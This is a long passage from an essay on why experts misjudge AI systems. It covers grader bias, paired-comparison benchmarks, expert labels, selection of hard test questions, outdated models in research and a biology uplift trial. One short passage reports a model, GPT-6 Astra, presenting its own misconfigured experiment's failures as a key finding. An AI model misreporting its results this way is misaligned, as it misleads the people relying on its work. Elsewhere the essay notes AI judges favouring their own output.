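The method that Logg and colleagues used on advice can also test whether experts are prejudiced against a machine's work. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues used it in *Do as AI say* (2021) with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight patients' X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, and two of the eight were deliberately wrong. Some doctors read that the suggestions came from an AI model, and the others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on a par with experts.

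Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they thought it came from AI. By comparison, they took off about one point when the advice was wrong. Among the other doctors, the AI label made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance too, so this is weak evidence that expertise causes the aversion, although Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the specialists were averse to AI advice.

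The rating also measured more than the quality of the advice. It combined four questions about whether the doctor agreed with the findings, found them useful, trusted the source and would consult it again. A doctor might reasonably prefer to consult a colleague who can answer follow-up questions, even if the written advice is the same. The label had no significant effect on the doctors' diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. A survey of these radiologists' opinions would have found a bias against AI that did not noticeably affect their decisions.

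The penalty disappeared in a later experiment. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct suggestions. Radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher when it had the AI label, which is effectively no difference. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but the effect was not significant in the analysis. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when they thought the advice came from AI.

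The wrong suggestions in the 2021 experiment might explain the different results. A radiologist who has caught CHEST-AI making a mistake may mark down its later suggestions more than she would mark down Dr. Johnson's. That would fit what Dietvorst and colleagues found about people who see an algorithm err, but neither experiment on radiologists tested it. Even if the half-point penalty is real, it is only a twelfth of the scale's range, which is too small to make an excellent system look useless.

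### Trained writers and AI prose

Even without a label, a text's style can reveal that a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a machine. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison.

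The table shows how often each group chose the machine's passage. The figures for prompted models follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| Readers | Prompted, better writing | Prompted, closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned, better writing | Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

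The trained writers rated the prompted models much lower than the general readers did, and they agreed with one another far more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. The trained writers were evidently responding to something consistent in the text that general readers either missed or did not mind. Whether they were right depends on the purpose of the grade. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should probably ask general readers, while a literary prize jury would find the writers' opinions more useful.

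It is less clear whether the writers disliked the prose or its source. They tended to reject the passages that AI-detection software rated as most likely to be machine-written. The software and the writers may have responded to the same bad habits, such as clichés, or the writers may have recognised the passages as machine-written and marked them down for that. Measured features of style, mainly clichés, explained only about 16% of the link between detection and rejection, so both explanations remain possible. Fine-tuning cut the share of passages that the software detected from 97% to 3%, but this would have raised the grades under either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by mislabelling the source of some passages.

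Some of the trained writers had written the human passages, though nobody graded their own. The trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passages more often than not, whereas professional rivalry would have led them to prefer the human passages in both rounds. A writer who had read only the prompted passages might have concluded that GPT-4o could not produce good literary prose. That conclusion would have been right about those passages but wrong about what the same model could do after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text typically cost $81 per author.

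### An error-free standard and a colleague's work

Graders can ask whether work is free of errors or whether it is as good as a colleague's, and the two questions can produce very different grades. Suppose that 30% of a machine's audit reports and 40% of a human auditor's are free of errors, and that the rest contain one error each. A grader who accepts only error-free work will pass 30% of the machine's reports. If the grader instead compares random pairs of reports, one from each, the machine's will have fewer errors 18% of the time and the same number 54% of the time, so it will match or beat the auditor's in 72% of comparisons.

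Both figures are accurate, but someone who hears the 30% without knowing the auditor's 40% may think the machine is far worse than a person. MYCIN's evaluators needed doctors' prescriptions for comparison for the same reason. The 72% can also mislead, because most of it consists of ties in which both reports contained an error.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, used paired comparisons. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Anthropic has since released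 several generations of better models, so that figure describes AI in 2025.

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that here too graders could have guessed the source from the style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Graders also disagreed about which work was better. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and disagreement of this kind can distort a win rate even when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently finds the right answer with probability a. Two graders then agree with probability

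a² + (1 − a)²

which equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82. If a machine's work is really better in a share t of the tasks, its measured win rate will be

0.82t + 0.18(1 − t).

A machine that is better on 20% of tasks will get a win rate of 31%, and one that is better on 90% will get 76%. Inconsistent graders therefore overrate weak machines and underrate strong ones. Taking the majority verdict on each task reduces this distortion. Averaging more graders' verdicts does not remove it, because each verdict is just as likely to be wrong.

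An AI system can also lose to a professional and still produce usable work. Other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated its work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, acceptable but weaker nearly half the time, and better than the professional's about 23% of the time. A manager who treated every loss as a failure would have greatly overestimated how often GPT-5 produced unusable work.

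Many of GPT-5's losses came from poor formatting. Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDF files it made. Patwardhan and colleagues got rid of them with a prompt that told the model to check its pages, and the improved prompt raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The graders were right to mark down a report covered in black squares, but a grader who took the squares as a sign that GPT-5 could not do the underlying work would have underrated it, because it was among the models that made the fewest accuracy errors.

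The earlier rule for checking a machine's proofs also applies to GDPval. The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's attempt took 109, so trying a model once saves time only if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made professionals slower. GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, would have made them about 1.1 times as fast.

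The tasks may also have suited models better than ordinary work does, because they came with precise instructions and all the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. So a professional who gives a model vague requests at work and rates it below its GDPval score may be reporting her experience accurately.

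Paired comparisons can also produce low grades. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI agents' work on freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, with work by paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with the 2026 model Fable 5. Even the higher figure is far below the 47.6% that a much older model achieved on GDPval. The judges had to decide whether a paying client would accept the work, which may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that the projects are harder for AI.

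### When experts supply the correct answers

Developers often measure how often a diagnostic program is right by asking doctors to label a set of images and counting how many of the program's answers match the labels. Researchers call these labels the ground truth, even though they may only be the doctors' opinions.

This method makes a program that is better than the doctors look worse than it is. Suppose that the labels are right for 90% of patients and the program is right for 95%, and that their errors are independent. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

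0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The program appears to be wrong about 14% of patients, nearly three times its true error rate. In about two-thirds of those cases, the label is wrong. A perfect program would score only 90% against these labels.

A less accurate doctor could get a higher score than this program. Suppose the doctors who wrote the labels have a colleague who trained at the same hospital, is right about 90% of patients, and shares half of their errors. The colleague and the labels are both right for 85% of patients and both wrong for 5%, so they agree on 90%, which is the colleague's score. A hospital comparing scores would choose the colleague over the program, although the program makes half as many errors.

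Experts' labels can also make a program look better than it is. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how the managers of a large American radiology department evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored highly against labels by qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the department tried them. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that labels record doctors' answers but not how doctors deal with uncertainty in reaching them. For example, the breast cancer tool used a single mammogram, while radiologists combine many sources of information about a patient.

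The value of an expert's label depends on whether anyone can check it. Radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on a first mammogram, according to research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite, but a biopsy or the patient's later records can reveal the mistake. Developers can use those results instead of a radiologist's opinion.

No such check exists for the tool that estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Doctors compare the X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. When the tool disagreed with the department's radiologists, nobody could establish which was wrong. The managers' disappointment is therefore better evidence about the breast cancer tool than about the bone age tool.

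### The case for strict graders

The strongest reason to trust strict graders is that they can point to specific faults. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

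Graders marked the work against lists of requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. They add that 65% does not necessarily mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

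In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Prejudice cannot explain this criticism, since anyone can check the limit and count the missing answers. But a grader who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake and given GPT-6 Astra credit for an interesting result.

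Benchmarks often miss such faults because their designers choose tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, as schools coach pupils for an exam. In ordinary work, someone has to find and correct each mistake, so a grader who overlooks mistakes will also underestimate how much work is left for people.

Strictness matters most when mistakes are expensive. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. The average task cost $361 when a person did it, and a company that used GPT-5's work unchecked would save almost all of that. But the savings would disappear if each catastrophe cost more than about $20,000, and a mistaken diagnosis could easily cost more.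 A lawyer or doctor may therefore be right to reject a machine because of rare disasters, even if its average record is good.

Epoch reached the same verdict on newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

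This 17-point gap is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it seems. Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The newer models also ranked in the opposite order on a different set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's grades are good evidence of which model would be more useful at Epoch, but they do not establish that benchmarks overrate GPT-6.2 Astra in general.

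Replacing strict human graders with AI models would be cheaper but could introduce another bias, as Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to compare AI and human work on GDPval's tasks. In a check with two other AI judges, any two of the three gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another about as often, but the AI judges could have agreed because they share a bias toward machine-written work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

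The finding that no model passed any task also depends on where Epoch set the pass mark. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it meets 65% of requirements on average, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. That rises to 14% of the time if it meets 82% on average, and 60% if it meets 95%. Requirements in real tasks are not independent, but a model can still improve a great deal before it passes many tasks. Someone who looks only at passes and failures will miss most of that improvement and may be surprised by how quickly models start passing.

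People might not always meet this standard either. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but their work fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. Whether the models succeeded depends on whether the grader compares their work with the contractor's or with what Epoch expects of employees.

Epoch's researchers also dropped chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, however much they improve. The low grades may be accurate for the remaining tasks, but a reader who concluded that AI could do none of Epoch's work would be underrating AI.

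## Hard test cases and outdated versions

An expert can correctly grade every answer she sees and still misjudge an AI system, because those answers may not be typical of it. Her test cases may be harder than the system's usual work, or she may have tried a version that is now a year old.

### What people infer from one answer

People expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for machines too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with school mathematics problems they had given to ChatGPT 3.5. They asked 911 participants to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved it. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

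On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, close to its actual score of 82%. But their estimates ranged from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest, while ChatGPT solved about 80% at every level. They overrated it by about 10 points on the easiest problems and underrated it by about 15 on the hardest, errors that a survey of overall scores alone would have missed almost entirely.

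The mistake comes from reasoning that works well for people. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 20%. A teacher sees one wrong answer and doesn't know which student wrote it. If the problem was hard, the weak student is twice as likely to have made the mistake (80% against 40%). If it was easy, the weak student is twenty times as likely (20% against 1%). One failure on an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of low ability in a student, but it was not strong evidence about ChatGPT, which failed easy and hard problems about equally often.

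Participants reasoned like the teacher when they used one of ChatGPT's answers to revise their estimate of how it would do on another problem. Dreyfuss and Raux found that a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. So a specialist who sees a model prove a difficult lemma may also expect too much of it on simple ones.

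A strange error can put people off more than an ordinary one that is just as useless. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install it nor a comparison of baby food brands helps, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the more human kind of mistake, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes made it look worse than it was.

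Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions, collecting 18,972 judgements on 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. They left it unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so people don't treat every error as evidence about how a model will do on every other question.

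Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. For random pairs of questions, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make people doubt the answering model's knowledge of chemistry, but a right answer would make little difference. An expert who has seen equal numbers of successes and failures may therefore have been influenced more by the failures.

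The same study also found overconfidence. Vafa and colleagues calculated how well people's predicted beliefs matched the actual performance of eight models. For users who would rely on a model only when they were at least 99% sure of it, the match was worst for GPT-4, the most capable model. After seeing GPT-4 answer correctly, people expected it to be right on other questions that it got wrong.

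The participants in both studies were members of the public. Specialists know better than the public which problems are hard for people, but this helps them predict an AI system's results only if the same problems are hard for the system.

### Trying only the hard cases

Specialists have good reasons to test a system on hard cases. They need no help with routine work, and a hard case seems a better test of skill. Suppose that a system succeeds on 80% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones, and that routine cases make up 90% of the workload. Its overall success rate is

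0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75.

An expert who tries only hard cases will see the system succeed 30% of the time. If she reports that figure as its overall success rate, she underrates it by 45 percentage points, even though she graded every case correctly.

She can include hard cases, but she has to count them separately. If she tries 20 routine cases and 20 hard ones and gets typical results, the system will succeed on 22 of the 40, or 55%. Weighting the two success rates by their shares of the workload gives 75% again. She needs a reasonable estimate of those shares, because every 10 percentage points of work she moves from routine to hard lowers the overall figure by 5 points.

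The 30% is still the right figure for her own work if junior staff handle the routine cases and she sees only what they pass on.

She may also try the system only on problems she has already failed to solve. Suppose she solves half of her hard cases herself, and the system solves 45% of the ones she can solve and 15% of the ones she can't. The system then solves 30% of her hard cases overall, but she sees it succeed on only 15% of the ones she tries. Those successes are still its most valuable, because if she can tell when it is right, they raise her own success rate on hard cases from 50% to 57.5%.

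Small samples make this worse. A system that solves 30% of hard cases has about a 15% chance of solving at most one of the first ten.

### Tests made of questions that models failed

Benchmark developers sometimes choose hard cases deliberately. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 specialist questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Contributors first tested their questions on several leading models, and the organisers generally rejected any that the models answered correctly. The organisers report that contributors made over 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers. Every model scored below 10% in the first version of the paper, from January 2025. Phan and colleagues point out that this selection partly explains the low scores.

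This selection makes the first score almost useless as a measure of how much specialist knowledge the models had. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and a model answers 800 correctly. The organisers keep only the 200 it got wrong, so it scores zero. If it had answered 950 correctly, they would have kept 50, and it would still have scored zero. Actual scores are a little above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt.

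The exam is better at measuring progress, because the questions stay much the same while the models change. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Some of the rise comes from the tools, which the first models did not have, and some may come from how the questions were selected. They were chosen because older models failed them, so a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will score higher than those models did.

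FrontierMath was hard for a different reason. Mathematicians wrote its problems to take an expert hours or days. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of them. Epoch AI had asked several leading mathematicians about the problems. Terence Tao called them extremely challenging and thought they would probably resist AI for several years at least. Timothy Gowers thought getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the time.

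Gowers was roughly right about the models available at the time, which could solve only a handful of the problems. Tao was talking about later models. According to Todd, the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, less than two years after the release. The mathematicians knew better than almost anyone how hard the problems were for people, but they could not tell from that how long the problems would stay hard for AI.

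### How fast an impression goes out of date

Calculating how much an old impression understates a system's ability requires a measure that, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, first attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. This length measures how difficult a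 task is for people, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours on a two-hour task.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An expert who gave it one such task ten times could easily have seen ten failures. She would have learned much more by giving it ten different tasks.

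METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. An early GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Suppose that ability is A today and doubles every d months. L months ago, it was A × 2^(−L/d). Someone whose impression was accurate then, and who has not changed it since, understates today's ability by a factor of

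A / (A × 2^(−L/d)) = 2^(L/d).

The table gives this factor for METR's three doubling times.

| Age of the impression | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 18 months | 6.9 | 18 | 71 |

At the middle rate, if the best model could handle one-hour tasks a year ago, the best model should now handle tasks of about seven hours. A programmer who judged the earlier model correctly but assumes that ability doubles once a year will expect two hours, which is too low by a factor of 3.5. The size of her error depends on how much progress she has failed to allow for.

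The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

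It is less clear what a doubling of the time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The finding also helps explain why human difficulty can be a poor guide to AI performance on short problems, like those in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, and a good guide on long ones.

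The most recent models are the hardest to assess. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly difficult to measure. When METR made its January estimates, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the time for the rest.

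AI may also improve more slowly at ordinary work than at METR's tidy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. A year-old impression of a research assistant could therefore be less out of date than the table suggests. If ability in a field doubles only every two years, a year-old impression understates it by a factor of 1.4.

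### Why early progress is easy to miss

When success rates are very low, a model can improve substantially without looking any better. In log odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 18.5%, because both multiply the odds of success by 2.04. Few people would notice the first rise, though most would notice the second.

Retesting may not reveal an improvement either. If an expert tries 50 hard problems, a version with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance of failing all of them, and a version with a 4% success rate has a 13% chance. She could therefore test both versions carefully and see no difference, even though the success rate had doubled.

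FrontierMath scores show the same effect. They rose by about 38 percentage points between the benchmark's release and the end of 2025, then by 54 points in the next nine months. In log odds, the two gains were at least 3.5 and about 3.2. Monthly progress sped up on both measures, but by far less in log odds.

METR's curve connects log odds to the lag formula. On the curve, the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. If the slope stays the same from one model to the next, each doubling of the horizon raises the log odds by that same amount on every task. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, the log odds change by 1.39 over 2.32 doublings, or about 0.6 per doubling. At one doubling every 131 days, the log odds rise by about 1.67 a year.

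| Success rate of the version she tried | Success rate a year later |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 95% | 99% |

On these assumptions, an expert who tried the old version on tasks it almost always completed has missed very little improvement. If she tried it on tasks it completed 10% or 50% of the time, she now underrates the new version by about 30 percentage points on those tasks. The impressions of experts who choose hard cases therefore often go out of date fastest.

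The two problems can combine. Suppose the expert who tried only hard cases and saw a 30% success rate did so a year ago. The same gain would raise the success rate from 30% to 70% on hard cases and from 80% to 96% on routine ones, making it 93% across the whole workload. Her estimate of 30% would now be 63 points too low, 45 because of her choice of cases and 18 because her test is a year old.

### Lee Sedol and Robert de Neufville

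In October 2015, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, judged the program by those games. Before his own match against it in March 2016, he predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but AlphaGo won 4–1. He had accepted that the program had probably improved since October but hadn't thought five months was long enough for it to challenge him.

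DeepMind later rated both versions on the Elo scale, which converts the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) give the version that played Fan Hui a rating of 3,144 and the version that played Lee 3,739. A gap of 595 points means that the newer version should beat the older one in

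1 / (1 + 10^(−595/400)) = 97%

of games. Lee may have judged the October games quite accurately. But he was about to play a program that would almost always have beaten the one he had studied, and he had no way to see its newer games.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he called that verdict "probably true at the time" but said that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. That month, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, including first. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

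De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. He is also cautious about the tournament results, which he compares to exhibition matches. If both of his verdicts were right, he made no level error in either year. But the systems had improved since the 2025 article, so anyone who still relied on it in August 2026 would have underrated them.

His reasons went out of date too. He had doubted that language models were suited to forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he dropped that objection after they solved important open problems in mathematics. He also came to think human judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed, because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. An expert who remembers why a system failed may need to check whether that reason still applies, even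 if she has no time for a full test.

### The age of the models in published research

Nobody seems to have measured which versions of AI professionals have in mind when they give an opinion of it, but there is good evidence about the age of the models in the studies they read.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model tested was 474 days at publication. The annual median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. This alone doesn't make the results wrong, because a successor is not necessarily better at the task studied.

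Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. In the journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. For 81% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. The models tested in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review, had a median age of 218 days.

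In medicine, the most rigorous studies tend to test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 publications and could date the model in about half. The average age of these models grew from about four months at the start of 2023 to 18 months by mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. A doctor who trusts only randomised trials is following good scientific practice, but their picture of AI will be nearly two years out of date.

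Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model rather than to the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other research, but that group included only 22 trials. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to finish would count as a study of a discontinued model, so slowness may explain more than they suggest.

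Researchers also often test a weaker model than the best one available at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not give a test date, so *Frontier Lag* usually had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that did give one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap or researchers who record dates also choose better models.

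A model's release date doesn't show whether researchers tested the strongest AI available. A cheaper model can be weaker than existing ones even on the day it is released, as GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o, which was already available. Researchers might also leave a model's reasoning mode off. Only 21% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

Abstracts often leave out the details a reader would need to correct for this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. They imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, without tools or reasoning, does badly at diagnosis. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper repeats the claim, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they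 do not know how many results would change with a better model.

The tested model also keeps getting older after publication. If a doctor read a typical 2025 article when it came out and remembers it a year later, her impression comes from a model about two and a half years old. That may still be the right evidence if her hospital runs the same model. If the hospital is about to buy a new one, she should find out which version the article tested before she gives her opinion.

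## When experts overrate AI

The mistakes described so far mostly make AI look worse than it is. But in two randomised trials from 2025, experts expected AI to help people far more than it did. Both trials measured uplift, meaning how much better people with access to an AI system do than people without it.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran one trial. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by one of the trial's organisers that METR (2026) published. If beginners could turn o3's advice into laboratory skill, many more people might be able to make dangerous viruses.

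Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in building a virus. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Scientists judged whether each piece of work met the standard without knowing which group it came from. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

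Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
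| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's organisers were also too optimistic, assuming success rates of 19% and 40% when they worked out how many participants they needed.

Even the superforecasters' 16% was almost certainly too high. If each of the 77 people with models had a 16% chance of succeeding, four or fewer would succeed in less than one in 250 such trials.

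The virologists were furthest off, but mostly because they overrated beginners. Their forecast for people without models was already 23 points too high, and that error has nothing to do with AI. They expected the models to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, and put the true multiple for the core tasks at 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. So the virologists may have predicted the effect of AI better than anyone else. (This comparison is rough. The medians for the two conditions may come from different people, and the researchers had not planned the pooled analysis in advance.)

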